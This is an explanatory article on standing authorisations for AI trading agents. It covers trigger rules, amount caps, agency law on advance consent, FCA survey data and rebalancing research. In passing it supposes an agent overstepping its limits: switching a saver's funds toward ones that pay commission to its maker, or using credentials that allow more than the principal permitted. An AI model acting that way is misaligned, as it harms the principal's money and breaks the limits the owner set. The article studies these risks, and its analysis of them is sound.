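# Standing authorisations for AI agents in finance: rebalancing rules, amount limits and other lasting permissions

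## AI agents that can move money, and the permissions they act under

A standing authorisation is a lasting permission that lets an AI agent trade or move money for the person whose money is at stake (the principal) without asking each time. It covers a class of future transactions and stays in force until it expires or the principal withdraws it. An AI agent here is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as placing orders, through the tools it has access to. For example, a principal who tells an agent to sell whenever a holding grows too large has given a standing authorisation, whereas telling it to sell ten shares of a named company this afternoon is a one-off instruction that ends once the sale is made.

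An investor who owns a lot of technology shares worries that a good year for the sector will leave her too dependent on it. She tells her agent that whenever technology shares exceed 35% of her portfolio, it may sell some of them and move the proceeds into her other holdings. Exceeding 35% is the trigger condition, which must be met before the agent may act. If her portfolio is worth $100,000, the agent may not sell when technology shares make up $34,000 of it, but may sell when they make up $36,000. She leaves the choice of which shares to sell, how many, and at what time of day to the agent's discretion.

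A man might let an agent manage his retirement plan, investing his contributions and switching money between funds, with a per-transaction cap of, say, $1,000. The agent may make any single transaction below that amount on its own. Anything larger needs trade approval, meaning he must confirm that particular transaction before the agent sends it.

"Continuous licensing" is a name for granting permissions like these two. The user grants the licence, which covers only the user's own money, whereas "licence" in finance usually means a regulator's permission to a firm. The phrase has no known author and is not an established legal term. The closest term in research is "standing delegation". *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses it for a long-lived grant from an agent's owner, under which the system issues a new short-lived permission for each round of work.

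"Continuous authorization" and "licensed" sound similar to standing authorisation but mean something different. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) uses the first term for continuous review of an agent's authority, arguing that a fixed permission suits a system badly when its risks and surroundings change while it acts. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) applies "licensed" to single actions rather than lasting permissions. Suppose a customer with two reservations asks an agent to cancel "my reservation". The cancellation is licensed only if the agent first got the customer to choose one or to authorise the cancellation as it stood, or if it mentioned the second reservation while the customer could still undo the cancellation. This is a useful test of whether an agent has understood a request.

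### How an agent reaches an account

A language model on its own can only produce text, so it cannot sell shares. According to *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026), an agent adds the ability to interpret a goal and split it into tasks, call outside tools and data, keep track of progress between steps, and revise the plan along the way. To sell a holding, the model writes a structured request naming the security, quantity and order type. The software around the model sends that request through a tool connection, which links the agent to the functions of a bank or broker. The broker checks that the request carries valid credentials and passes the order to the market. The model then receives a report of the result and uses it to choose the next step.

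The tool connection is often an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that an institution's computers accept from other software. Most links between North American banks and outside apps now use APIs that run on tokens, according to *Agentic AI, Open Finance, & Technical Standards* (2026), a paper from FDX, the body that writes the standards for these links. A token is a credential that replaces the customer's password and can grant fewer rights. These links developed as a way to share data, and the right to read a balance is very different from the right to place a trade.

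The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a newer route, is an open standard that gives AI systems a common way to use outside tools and data, so developers don't have to build a separate link for every service. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), a review for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), reports that the payments company Stripe built MCP support that lets agents read payment data, create checkout sessions and manage subscriptions. The review also notes that MCP lacks strong identity guarantees, clear mandate structures and strong audit standards, because its designers meant it for general use rather than regulated finance. In the UK, an agent can contact a firm with no verified identity, and the firm cannot tell it from an impersonator.

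The actions an AI agent's connection makes possible often differ from those its principal permits. For example, a credential may allow the agent to place any order in an account when the principal has permitted it only to trim technology shares above 35%. One way to reduce the difference is to restrict the connection itself. Kirui (2026) reported in *eToro Lets Investors Delegate Trades to AI Agents* that the broker eToro began in March 2026 to let customers link their own agents to a separate sub-account with a set budget, starting from $200, through an API key with restricted scope. The American brokers Robinhood and Public also let customers connect agents that trade on set criteria.

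Another option is to make the agent ask for permission before every step, but that largely defeats the purpose of using an agent. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents and 21 research papers and open-source systems. It found that the commercial products tended to offer AI-based guardrails, which users cannot always control, as the only alternative to constant permission requests. A standing authorisation with a stated trigger or cap is a different alternative, since the principal sets the limit beforehand and can read it.

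### Lasting permissions before AI agents

People have long given lasting permissions over their money. With a standing order, a customer tells the bank to pay a fixed sum to a fixed recipient on fixed dates. With a direct debit, the customer lets the recipient collect the money, and the amount can change from one bill to the next. Some UK banks also support variable recurring payments, in which the customer consents once to a series of payments by a third party and sets a maximum for each payment and for each period, which is quite close to the retirement saver's cap.

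Investors also give standing authorisations. With a limit order, an investor instructs a broker to buy or sell a stated quantity at a stated price or better, and the order can stay open for weeks until the market reaches that price. A robo-adviser, an online service that manages portfolios with software, rebalances automatically by trading to restore the target mix when holdings drift from it. Under discretionary management, a human manager picks and trades investments within a written mandate, without asking the client first.

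The technology-share rule falls between a standing order, which leaves nothing to judgement, and a discretionary manager, who is paid for judgement. Its trigger is as mechanical as a limit order's, but choosing which shares to sell resembles a manager's decision. Clients accept that kind of choice from a human partly because the human is accountable for it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* points out that agents have no professional responsibility, no career or reputation to protect, and no exposure to the penalties that human decision-makers face. If that is right, clients have to rely more on written limits with an agent than with a fund manager.

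### Between approving and observing

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond, and it published his review in July 2026. Mills describes AI's growing autonomy in five steps, based on how the human's role changes.

| Role of the human | What the AI does | Example from Mills |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on demand with a defined task | Summarises the terms of a product |
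| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the human | Compares savings products as the customer refines the search |
| Consultant | Leads the work and seeks guidance | Builds a plan for switching products and asks for preferences |
| Approver | Prepares or starts actions, while the human signs off key steps | Prepares a transfer for approval |
| Observer | Acts continuously within limits set in advance | Carries out actions and logs them for review |

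In the middle role, the human acts as a consultant to the AI, though it is easy to assume the reverse. The review is not quite consistent about this role. In its executive summary, the AI recommends and the human decides, but in its chart of the five roles, the AI leads and the human gives guidance. The difference matters little for standing authorisations, which belong to the later roles.

More exactly, they belong between approver and observer. The man with the capped retirement plan is an approver when his agent proposes to move $5,000 and an observer when it moves $200. The investor with the technology rule is an observer of every sale that the rule covers, but she is an approver again if her agent proposes a sale outside the rule, such as when technology shares stand at 33%. Han draws the line in the same place for wealth management, where an agent that acts with approval will "execute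 approved rebalance" and one at the next level will "rebalance autonomously", though the software may be identical in both cases.

An approver who is paying attention can refuse a bad trade before it happens, but an observer only finds out afterwards, so a badly set limit can produce a string of bad trades before anyone notices. Mills links the observer role to harder problems of accountability and redress for this reason, and writes that consent may become "more continuous and conditional", with consumers setting boundaries in advance instead of approving each step.

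It is less clear how soon consumers will reach that stage. Mills expects them to act mainly as consultants and approvers of their agents, and as observers only "in rare cases", though an annex to the same review expresses hope for safe and effective observing by the 2030s. One obstacle is that UK open banking, the system through which customers let other firms use their bank accounts, is designed for a human who clicks "approve". Mills concludes that its consent model cannot accommodate an agent acting over days or weeks. That seems too strong for simple payments, since variable recurring payments already run on a single consent, and Nordic APIs' *Can AI Agents Work With Open Finance* lists automatic payments within "fixed constraints defined in a consent" among the possible uses for agents. The conclusion is more convincing for a permission that spans several firms and kinds of product,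 for which the UK has no standard form. The FCA now plans a framework for agentic finance that covers agent identity and delegated authority, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

### Who would grant one

For the review, the research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a day-to-day bank account in April 2026, using an online panel with quotas to match the population. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026) gives the method and results. Each respondent read three scenarios about AI in one area of personal finance, such as insurance or investing. In the first, the AI only made recommendations. In the second, it could act but asked permission each time. In the third, it acted by itself on instructions or goals set in advance, which is effectively a standing authorisation.

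Willingness to use the service fell from 36% to 30% to 20% across the three versions. The review's headline that one in five adults are already open to AI making decisions for them is based on the last figure. Most of that group were tentative, with 16% saying they would probably use such a service and 4% that they definitely would. Of the whole sample, 68% said they would not use it, and 41% said they definitely would not. Among people who had used AI before, 28% were willing to use it.

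The results for saving and investing, the area closest to both examples above, were 34%, 28% and 20%. Across all five areas, 30% of people aged 25 to 34 would use the autonomous version, compared with 9% of those aged 65 to 74. On these figures, few retired people would use an agent to manage a retirement plan.

The survey asked about hypothetical products, so the answers depend partly on how those products were described. In the autonomous version for investments, the AI would make changes "when it thinks they are needed", following instructions about things like building a safety cushion or growing the respondent's money. The description included no specific limits, such as a 35% trigger or a $1,000 cap. A tighter permission might appeal to more people, but the survey did not test this.

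The survey gives some idea of what puts people off. When rating their concerns on a seven-point scale, 59% chose one of the top three points for AI leading them to lose control over their money, 62% for mistakes that would cost them money, and 67% for being left unprotected if something went wrong. Among people who had used AI, three quarters trusted it to explain things clearly, but only 23% trusted it to avoid misleading information and 21% to handle personal information responsibly.

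Yonder also estimated which expected benefits best predicted willingness to use each version. Saving time ranked first when the AI made recommendations and when it asked permission, but seventh of eight when it acted autonomously, behind benefits including less stress, fewer mistakes and a lower risk of fraud. People seem to care more about safety than speed once an assistant can trade without asking, so a provider that sells standing authorisations on convenience could be making the wrong pitch.

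Respondents were often wrong about what protection they had, especially those already using AI for their personal finances. Yonder asked what someone could do if investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool such as ChatGPT went wrong. 40% of all respondents chose the correct answer, that there is no formal route to redress. Among those who already used AI for their personal finances, 41% picked at least one form of protection they did not have, compared with 21% of all respondents.

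## How a standing authorisation differs from a one-off instruction

A standing authorisation has nine parts: a principal, an agent, the actions it permits, a trigger condition, limits, the discretion it leaves, a duration, a means of revocation and a duty to report. At first, the investor with the technology rule didn't say how much the agent could sell or when the rule would lapse, and the man with the capped retirement plan limited the size of each transaction but not the number of transactions. The table fills those gaps with plausible terms and includes a one-off instruction for comparison.

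| Part | Technology-share rule | Capped retirement plan | "Sell ten shares of this chipmaker this afternoon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | The investor | The saver | The investor |
| Agent | Her AI agent, working in one brokerage account | His AI agent, working in the plan | Her AI agent |
| Permitted actions | Sell technology shares and put the proceeds into her other holdings | Invest contributions and switch money between the plan's funds | One sale |
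| Trigger condition | Technology shares exceed 35% of the portfolio | A contribution arrives, or the agent judges that a switch would help | None |
| Limits | No sale may take technology shares below 30% | Less than $1,000 a transaction, at most $3,000 a month | Ten shares |
| Discretion | Which shares, how many, what time of day | Which funds, how much, when | The minute of the sale |
| Duration | Twelve months | Until the end of the tax year | Ends with the sale |
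| Revocation | A message to the agent or a switch in the broker's app | Notice to the agent and the plan provider | Cancelling the order before it fills |
| Duty to report | A notice after each sale, with the percentage that set it off | A monthly list of transactions | A confirmation |

The one-off instruction has no trigger condition because giving it starts the sale. It needs no separate limit or end date, since "ten shares" sets the limit and the sale ends the permission. Revocation hardly matters when the order fills within minutes. In a standing authorisation, the principal has to state all of these terms, and omitting one can give the agent far more authority than she intended. Without the 30% floor, for instance, a reading of 36% would allow the agent to sell every technology share she owns without breaking the rule.

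Researchers who define permissions for AI agents have arrived at many of the same terms. *Delegation Rights* (2026), on users' right to let software act in their online accounts, requires that the user can withdraw the permission, that it never exceeds her own rights, and that the agent acts as her representative without becoming a new account holder. A permission she can't withdraw starts to resemble a transfer of the account. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds two terms that neither principal has thought about. One limits how many times an agent may pass its authority on to another agent, which matters because agents often hand parts of a task to other software. The other makes the permission valid only if several principals approve, which would suit a couple with a joint account.

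An agent has to report more under a standing authorisation than after a one-off instruction. Human agents already have to keep records of the principal's money and inform the principal of all material facts, according to LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals*. A confirmation is enough after a one-off sale because the investor can compare it with what she asked for, but after a sale under the 35% rule she also needs to know which permission the agent relied on and what reading triggered the sale. She needs this because, as *Artificial Id* (2026) explains, holding a user's credential is not enough to show that the user authorised a particular action. The record therefore has to connect each action to the agent that took it and to the part of the delegation that covered it.

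### Approving an act and approving a rule

When the investor tells her agent to sell ten shares this afternoon, she has seen the price, knows roughly what the sale will bring in, and has her own reasons for selling. When she approves the 35% rule in January, she can't know whether it will lead to one sale by the summer, or six, or none. She is approving a kind of sale before the facts that would trigger it exist. The agent or the broker's software later checks whether the condition holds, and she may not be watching when it does.

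One-off instructions also involve some uncertainty, since the price can move before the order reaches the market. But the delay usually lasts minutes and affects one sale of a known size.

An act is also much easier to check against a one-off instruction than against a standing authorisation. *DelegationBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios about when agents should ask before acting, includes a pair in which an agent proposes the same calendar edit after two different requests. One user asked it to move a meeting to 3 PM, and the other asked it to review the calendar for conflicts and report back. Anyone who reads the requests can see that only the first user asked for the edit. Under a standing authorisation, the request may be months old and doesn't mention the particular trade, so someone has to compare the trade and the current facts with the rule.

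*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules instead of approving every action. It calls the set of actions an agent may take without asking a "delegation envelope". In its example, a company's travel agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, but must refer an international trip to a human. An action falls inside the envelope only if it fits what the user asked for, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted method and is within the agent's authority. A sale under the technology rule could meet the other three conditions but fail on evidence if, say, the agent calculated the 35% from last week's prices.

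A law dating from 1877, in the South Dakota Legislature's *Definition and Kinds of Agency*, calls someone who acts for a particular transaction a "special agent" and every other agent a general agent. The labels are a little misleading here, because they depend on whether the agent acts once or many times, regardless of how much the agent may decide. A person hired to apply the 35% rule would count as a general agent even though the rule is narrow.

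### Duration and discretion

How long a permission lasts is a separate question from how much it leaves the agent to decide. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the broker's guide for customers who connect an AI agent, illustrates this with two sample requests. In one, the customer asks the agent to look through news and industry reports and build a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain. This is a single task, but the agent chooses every company. In the other, the customer tells the agent to buy $100 of a named stock "every time the price decreases 2% or more" in a day. That instruction could apply for years, yet it leaves the agent almost nothing to decide.

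| Permission | How long it lasts | Discretion it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Sell ten named shares this afternoon | One transaction | Almost none |
| Build a portfolio of little-known AI suppliers | One task | High |
| Standing order for $200 a month | Until the customer cancels it | None |
| Fixed rebalancing rule: return to 60% shares and 40% bonds every quarter, by a set formula | Until the customer cancels it | Almost none |
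| Technology-share rule | Twelve months | Moderate |
| Full discretionary mandate | Until the client or manager ends it | High, within the written mandate |
| "Keep my retirement on track" | Possibly decades | Very high |

The retirement goal ranks above the discretionary mandate because it leaves more for the agent to decide. A mandate normally specifies the kinds of assets the manager may buy and the level of risk the client accepts. The goal specifies neither, and "on track" could refer to a sum of money, an income or a retirement date, so the agent has to interpret the goal before it can choose what to buy.

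Scales of AI autonomy mostly measure discretion and supervision. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security risks in agentic commerce, uses four levels for financial agents. At level 0, the agent only advises. At level 1, it carries out types of transaction that a human has approved in advance, within strict limits, and humans decide the exceptions. At level 2, it makes a broad range of transactions under a policy, with periodic human review. At level 3, humans set only high-level goals and constraints. The capped retirement plan fits level 1 fairly well. But the levels don't depend on how long a permission lasts, so a one-week permission and a ten-year permission can sit at the same level.

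A principal who confuses how long a permission lasts with how much discretion it gives may choose the wrong safeguard. An agent with full discretion could ruin an account in an afternoon, while a standing order can run for twenty years without any payment exceeding its fixed sum. An expiry date guards against changes in the principal's circumstances, whereas a limit or a narrower list of actions guards against bad choices by the agent.

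The amount of discretion also depends on what carries out the permission. A conventional trading program follows rules its programmers wrote beforehand, and a standing order fails if the account is empty. An AI agent responsible for the same payment might wait for payday, ask the recipient for more time, or find another way to pay. A cloud computing subscription takes the same sum every month, but an agent could check usage, market prices and the budget before deciding how much to pay. The user can also change an agent's instructions partway through in ordinary language. For a task as predictable as a fixed monthly transfer, this flexibility adds complexity and has little benefit.

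Two customers could sign identically worded permissions and give away different amounts of discretion if one has a fixed program and the other has an agent. The payments industry has not yet settled where a fixed program ends and an agent begins. Clifford Chance's *roundtable on agentic payments and the emerging regulatory landscape* (2026), the law firm's account of a discussion among people working on these payments, reports that one of the hurdles with no proposed solution was the lack of a workable definition of agentic payments and of how they differ from payments that humans start.

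### Three borderline cases

Suppose the investor owns 50,000 shares in a small company and tells her agent to sell them all over three weeks without pushing the price down. This is a one-off instruction, although it resembles a standing authorisation in that the agent will place hundreds of orders and choose the size and timing of each. She identified the whole sale at the start, each order uses up part of the permission, and the permission ends when the last share is sold. The 35% rule, by contrast, still applies in full after ten sales. A sale this long still calls for some of the same protections as a standing authorisation, such as a lowest acceptable price, daily reports and a way to stop halfway.

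"Sell my 100 shares if the price falls to $50" is a one-off instruction, even though it has a trigger condition, might wait for months and could take effect while the investor is asleep. It covers one sale of known size and ends with that sale. It would become a standing authorisation if she changed "if" to "whenever" and let the agent buy the shares back between sales. The one-off order still shares one weakness with a standing authorisation, because she may have changed her mind about the company since she placed it.

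The last case is a rule that runs for years but requires approval for every trade. The agent watches the portfolio, proposes a sale whenever technology shares pass 35%, and waits for the investor to confirm. It has lasting permission to watch and propose, but no standing authorisation to trade, because the investor authorises each sale separately, when she can see its details. Mao and colleagues make a similar distinction when they exclude tools that need human confirmation, which they call "co-pilot systems", from their definition of an autonomous financial agent.

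A single sentence from the investor could turn this rule into a standing authorisation. Robinhood warns customers that an agent can trade without confirmation if they have asked it to act without their approval. The rule would also become a standing authorisation if the agent gave the investor 24 hours to object and then went ahead. Her silence would not necessarily mean she approved, because she could be on a plane for most of that time.

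### Whether earlier consent covers an unseen trade

Suppose that in March the agent sells 40 shares under the rule the investor approved in January. She learns of the sale afterwards and dislikes it. The case for saying that she consented to it anyway has four premises:

1. A person can consent to a class of acts without approving each one.
2. The investor understood the class when she gave the permission.
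3. This sale belongs to the class.
4. Her consent still stood when the agent made the sale.

The permission justifies the sale only if all four are true, however well the trade turned out. If they are, she consented to the sale even though she had never seen it.

#### Consent to a class

The philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the best reason to doubt that anyone can consent to a whole class of acts. In *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), she argues that people consent to something under a description, and that their consent doesn't automatically extend to its consequences or its more specific details. A patient can agree to an operation without thinking she has agreed to its likely after-effects. Likewise, the investor agreed to "sell some technology shares above 35%" without considering a sale of 40 shares in one company on a particular Tuesday, or the tax bill that followed.

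If O'Neill's objection ruled out the 35% rule, it would also rule out most one-off instructions. Nobody who says "sell ten shares" specifies the buyer, the exact second of the sale or its effect on their taxes. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking informed consent in bioethics*, themselves hold that consent cannot be fully specific and that more specific consent isn't always ethically better. The investor also agreed that the agent would choose the shares, so the description she approved included that choice. It didn't include the tax bill, so O'Neill's objection still applies to that. A broker who wants the permission to cover the tax bill should mention it when the investor sets up the rule.

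The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, lets a principal consent in advance to a class of acts. *Defining agency and its scope* (DeMott, 2015) describes the principal's consent as an "advance expression of the principal's will" that can bind her to later transactions even if by then she would prefer not to be bound. The law requires more specific consent when an agent wants to do something otherwise disloyal, such as taking a benefit from the other side of a deal. Even then, under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of US law, the principal may consent to a specified type of act if she could reasonably expect such acts to occur. These rules assume that the agent is a person, so they apply to AI agents only by analogy. They also show that consent to a class of acts has limits. A saver who lets an agent switch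 between funds, for example, hasn't thereby agreed to switches that favour funds paying commission to the agent's maker.

#### Whether the principal understood

Plenty of people agree to things they don't understand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, many people in medical trials don't understand the statistics on risk, or that they might get a placebo. People are unlikely to do better in finance. In the FCA's survey, many people who already used AI for their finances were wrong about what protection they had. The retirement saver might well mistake a $1,000 cap on each transaction for a cap on his losses.

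Some philosophers answer that consent is valid if the person had a fair chance to understand and nobody deceived them. Others say it is enough that the person knows their understanding is poor and chooses to go ahead. Both answers are better at defending whoever asked for the consent than at showing that the principal knew what she was approving. They also apply better to a doctor who has explained a treatment twice than to a company that wrote a confusing settings page and profits when customers accept it.

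A trading rule is easier to understand than most medical treatments because the investor can test it on past data. A broker could show the investor every sale that the 35% rule would have caused over the previous five years, with the price and the tax due on each. This works best for rules that leave the agent little discretion, and badly for a goal like "keep my retirement on track", which the agent might interpret differently next year.

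#### Whether the trade belongs to the class

Even a principal who understands her own rule may disagree with the agent about what it covers. People often disagree about this among themselves. Three computer science students with experience of AI labelled all 156 scenarios in *DelegationBench*, choosing among four responses that included acting, asking for a missing fact and asking for permission. They were unanimous on 79 scenarios, split two to one on 70, and reached no majority on the other seven. Their agreement score was 0.54 on whether the agent should simply act and 0.44 on which of the four responses it should give, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

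Those scenarios involved tasks like deleting files and editing calendars. Many came in pairs that differed in a single detail, so they probably contain more close calls than ordinary use would. Disagreement over a numerical trigger should be rarer, because once the investor has decided which companies count as technology, checking whether they make up more than 35% of her portfolio only takes arithmetic.

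A goal is much more open to dispute. Under the rule in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, an agent's authority includes acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. If the objective is to keep a retirement on track, almost any switch between funds could pass that test. South Dakota's code provides a useful limit, because an agent given authority partly in general and partly in specific terms gets "no higher powers than those specifically mentioned". On that reading, a saver who states the goal and then lists three permitted actions has authorised only those three.

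Trades that each fall within the authorised class can also add up to a result the principal never wanted. Armesto and Kolb note that an organisation may let someone draft payments and approve payments, but not do both for the same payment. The investor's rule lets her agent sell technology shares and put the proceeds into her other holdings, with no similar limit on the combination. If one of those holdings is a fund full of technology companies, the agent could follow the rule exactly and leave her as dependent on the sector as before. She can prevent this only with a condition on the whole sequence of trades, such as a requirement that her total exposure to technology must fall.

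For doubtful cases, Armesto and Kolb propose that an agent act alone only when the probability that an action passes all four of their tests reaches a threshold, which is higher for more serious actions. The saver's agent might need to be 90% sure before moving $50 and 99% sure before moving $900, and would otherwise ask him. The idea is sensible but untested, and it depends on the agent judging accurately how sure it should be. If the principal can state the condition in numbers, an ordinary program outside the model can check it, and the agent's confidence matters much less.

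#### Whether the consent still stands

By March the investor may have lost her job, or decided to own more technology shares after all. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) rejects the idea that consent to agents is static, and notes that agents work through many steps while the user is absent. The agent may have changed too. Han argues that firms should renew an agent's authority whenever its model or the software around it changes materially, because outside providers update models on their own schedules. The agent the investor tried in January could be running on a different model by March without her doing anything.

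The usual reply is that she could have withdrawn the permission. Under the American Law Institute's summary, a revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it, but authority also ends without a revocation if circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. DeMott likewise expects an agent to read its instructions in light of the principal's present wishes. A human adviser who hears that a client has lost her job would probably call before selling anything. An AI agent that receives only prices and percentages won't learn of the job loss, so this safeguard is far weaker for standing authorisations than for the human relationships it came from.

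That relies mostly on the investor's silence, which is poor evidence. O'Neill warns that people may fail to object because they haven't noticed or understood what is going on. Monitoring may not help enough either. Kolt (2026), who applies agency law and economics to AI agents, doubts that it will be effective when agents make decisions that people can't interpret, at great speed and scale. The reply is more convincing if the investor receives clear reports and can stop the agent in one step. It is stronger still if the permission expires unless she renews it, because the rule then ends if she stops paying attention.

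## Conditions that trigger action: the rebalancing rule

The investor's 35% rule is a form of rebalancing, which means trading to bring a portfolio back towards its chosen mix. Pension funds and fund companies have rebalanced by written rule for decades, so there is plenty of research on when to trade and how much. Her rule has a trigger but doesn't set a target, which is the share of technology she wants to hold. Suppose she sets the target at 30%, the same as the floor in her permission.

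### From a percentage to an order

Her portfolio starts at $100,000, with $30,000 in technology shares. Technology then rises 40% while everything else stays flat. Each time the rule runs, the software goes through six steps:

1. It reads the quantity of every holding from the broker and multiplies each by a current price. Technology comes to $42,000 and the whole portfolio to $112,000.
2. It divides the first figure by the second, which gives 37.5%.
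3. It compares 37.5% with the 35% trigger and finds that it may sell.
4. It works out the size of the sale. Returning to the 30% target leaves $33,600 in technology, so the agent sells $8,400. Returning only to 35% leaves $39,200, so it sells $2,800.
5. It sends the sale to the broker and buys other holdings with the proceeds.
6. It waits for the broker to confirm both trades before it checks again.

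The last step is easy to forget, but without it the software could check again before the first sale went through, still measure technology at 37.5%, and send a second order for $8,400. The two sales would take technology down to 22.5%, well below her floor. The amount in step 4 is correct only if the money stays in the portfolio. If she withdrew the proceeds, the portfolio would shrink with each sale, and the agent would have to sell $12,000 to reach 30%.

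If technology starts at a share w and rises by r while nothing else moves, its new share is w(1 + r) / (1 + wr). With a starting share of 30%, technology reaches the 35% trigger after a rise of about 25.6%. The sale that restores the target is w(1 − w)r times the portfolio's original value. For a 40% rise in technology, that is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.4 × $100,000 = $8,400. Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone (2025), in *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing*, use the same arithmetic for a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. A 10% rise in stocks lifts their share to 62.26% and requires a sale worth 2.4% of the original portfolio.

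The rule can take effect even if technology doesn't rise. Technology's share also reaches 35% if it stays flat while her other holdings fall by about 20.4%, or if she takes about $14,300 out of those holdings to pay for a new kitchen. She might be glad to sell after a boom and unhappy to sell after a crash elsewhere, but the rule triggers a sale in both cases unless she adds a condition.

She also has to decide how far a sale should reduce technology's share. Selling only $2,800 leaves it at the trigger, so the next small rise sets off another sale. If the agent sold down to 30%, technology would again have to outpace the rest of the portfolio by 25.6% before the next sale. She could choose a level in between, such as 34%, which means selling $3,920. Technology could then gain about 4.5% on the rest before the agent sold again.

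### Calendar, threshold and combined rules

*Rational rebalancing* (Zhang, Ahluwalia and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the fund company Vanguard, breaks a rebalancing rule into three choices: how often to check, how far to let holdings drift, and how far back to trade. A calendar rule requires trading on fixed dates, regardless of how far holdings have drifted. A threshold rule requires a daily check, with a trade only when a holding has drifted past its limit. A combined rule requires checks on fixed dates, with a trade only if a holding is past its limit on one of those dates.

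The three can behave very differently in the same market. Suppose technology climbs 40% by mid-February and falls back to its starting level by the end of March.

| Rule | What happens that quarter |
|---|---|
| Calendar: return to 30% at the end of each quarter | No trade, because technology is back at 30% by then |
| Threshold: check daily, return to 30% when above 35% | A sale of about $5,400 on the way up, soon after technology has gained 25.6% |
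| Combined: check at each month's end, return to 30% when above 35% | A sale at the end of February, if technology is still above 35% |

People use "combined" for two nearly opposite rules. In the Vanguard paper, a trade requires both that a scheduled date has arrived and that a holding has breached its limits. Harvey and colleagues describe the Sacramento County Employees' Retirement System, whose manager rebalances every quarter and also between quarters if a holding breaches its limits, so either condition is enough. An investor who asks for "quarterly rebalancing with 5% bands" could mean either rule.

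The "5%" is also ambiguous. Young (2024), in *What's The Best Approach for Portfolio Rebalancing?*, written for the fund company T. Rowe Price, distinguishes fixed from relative bands. A fixed (or absolute) band counts percentage points, so a 5% band around a 30% target runs from 25% to 35%. A relative band is a percentage of the target, so a 5% band around 30% allows only 1.5 points either way, from 28.5% to 31.5%. A 25% relative band would put the upper limit at 37.5%, exactly where technology stands in the example, so the agent would sell if the rule used "reaches" but not if it used "exceeds".

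Fixed bands make large holdings trigger most of the trades. With a 3-point band, a holding with a 36% target reaches its upper limit when it outperforms the rest of the portfolio by about 14%, while a holding with a 4% target has to outperform by about 81%. Relative bands, which are set as a percentage of each target, reduce this difference. The choice of band matters for a portfolio with a dozen targets, but an investor whose rule covers one large group of shares can avoid the problem by stating the trigger as 35% of the portfolio.

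### What the research supports

The main arguments for threshold rules are that they reduce trading costs and control drift. Zhang, Ahluwalia and colleagues (2024), in *The rebalancing edge*, ran 10,000 simulations of a portfolio of 60% stocks and 40% bonds over ten years. Their threshold rule triggers a trade when stocks are 2 percentage points from their target and brings them back only to 1.75 points away. They compared this rule with monthly and quarterly rebalancing all the way to the target.

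| | Threshold | Monthly | Quarterly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalances in ten years | 92 | 120 | 40 |
| Average trade, buying plus selling, as a share of the portfolio | 0.88% | 2.00% | 3.68% |
| Yearly trading cost on $100,000 | $51 | $221 | $183 |
| Largest drift in a year, in percentage points | 1.98 | 2.41 | 3.33 |

The threshold rule costs less because it makes smaller trades, and large trades cost proportionally more. It also keeps a portfolio closer to its target in a crash. In a replay of March 2020, the threshold portfolio stayed within about 2 points of its target, while the monthly one drifted as much as 7 points and the quarterly one as much as 10. Vanguard's retirement funds use this rule, and the market turmoil of April 2025 triggered two rebalances in two weeks, according to Vanguard's *Portfolio rebalancing* (2025).

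A household would not get most of these savings. The simulated costs include the effect on prices of a whole family of retirement funds trading at the same time, whereas an investor who sells $8,400 of shares in large, heavily traded companies barely affects their price. Even for the funds, the overall risk-adjusted benefit over quarterly rebalancing was 0.05% a year in the simulations, or $50 on $100,000.

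The 2024 comparison also leaves out annual rebalancing, which did best in the 2022 paper by Zhang and colleagues. For the same 60/40 mix, they valued it at 0.27% a year more than monthly rebalancing and 0.14% more than quarterly. Annual checks with a threshold of 1 to 5 points did about as well. The result depends heavily on volatile markets. When they sorted the simulations into five groups by volatility, annual rebalancing led by 1.52% in the most volatile group, but monthly rebalancing did better in two of the others.

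Only 13% of the annual rule's advantage over the monthly one came from lower trading costs. The rest came from market returns, largely because an investor who rebalances less often earns more of the extra return that shares offer for their risk. This is a poor reason for the investor with the technology rule to wait, because she would earn that return by bearing the kind of risk she wants to reduce.

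The same paper calls threshold rules impractical for people who manage their own money, because someone has to check the portfolio every day. Software removes that objection, with or without an AI agent. But easier checking is no reason to trade more often. Daryanani (2008), in *Opportunistic Rebalancing*, argued for checking portfolios often but trading rarely. He tested 49 rules on market data from 1992 to 2004, combining seven band widths with seven checking intervals. When the rules allowed a trade only if a holding was 20% away from its target in relative terms, checking at least every two weeks earned roughly twice the extra return of checking once a year.

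That extra return was small to begin with. Over the full 13 years, checking every quarter with a 20% band returned 9.57% a year, against 9.19% with no rebalancing. During the long market rise of 1994 to 1998, rebalancing reduced returns. The results also depended on the month in which the test began, so Daryanani averaged twelve starting dates.

Using daily data from 1998 to 2023, Young also found that wider bands did better. The best rule used either a fixed band of 3 percentage points or a relative band of 25%, depending on the portfolio. The analysis covers many ten-year periods starting a week apart, but 25 years contain only two decades that don't overlap, so there is much less independent evidence than the number of periods suggests. Both authors worked for firms that offer automatic rebalancing. An earlier Vanguard paper, *Best practices for portfolio rebalancing* by Zilbering, Jaconetti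 and Kinniry (2015), found no optimal frequency or threshold.

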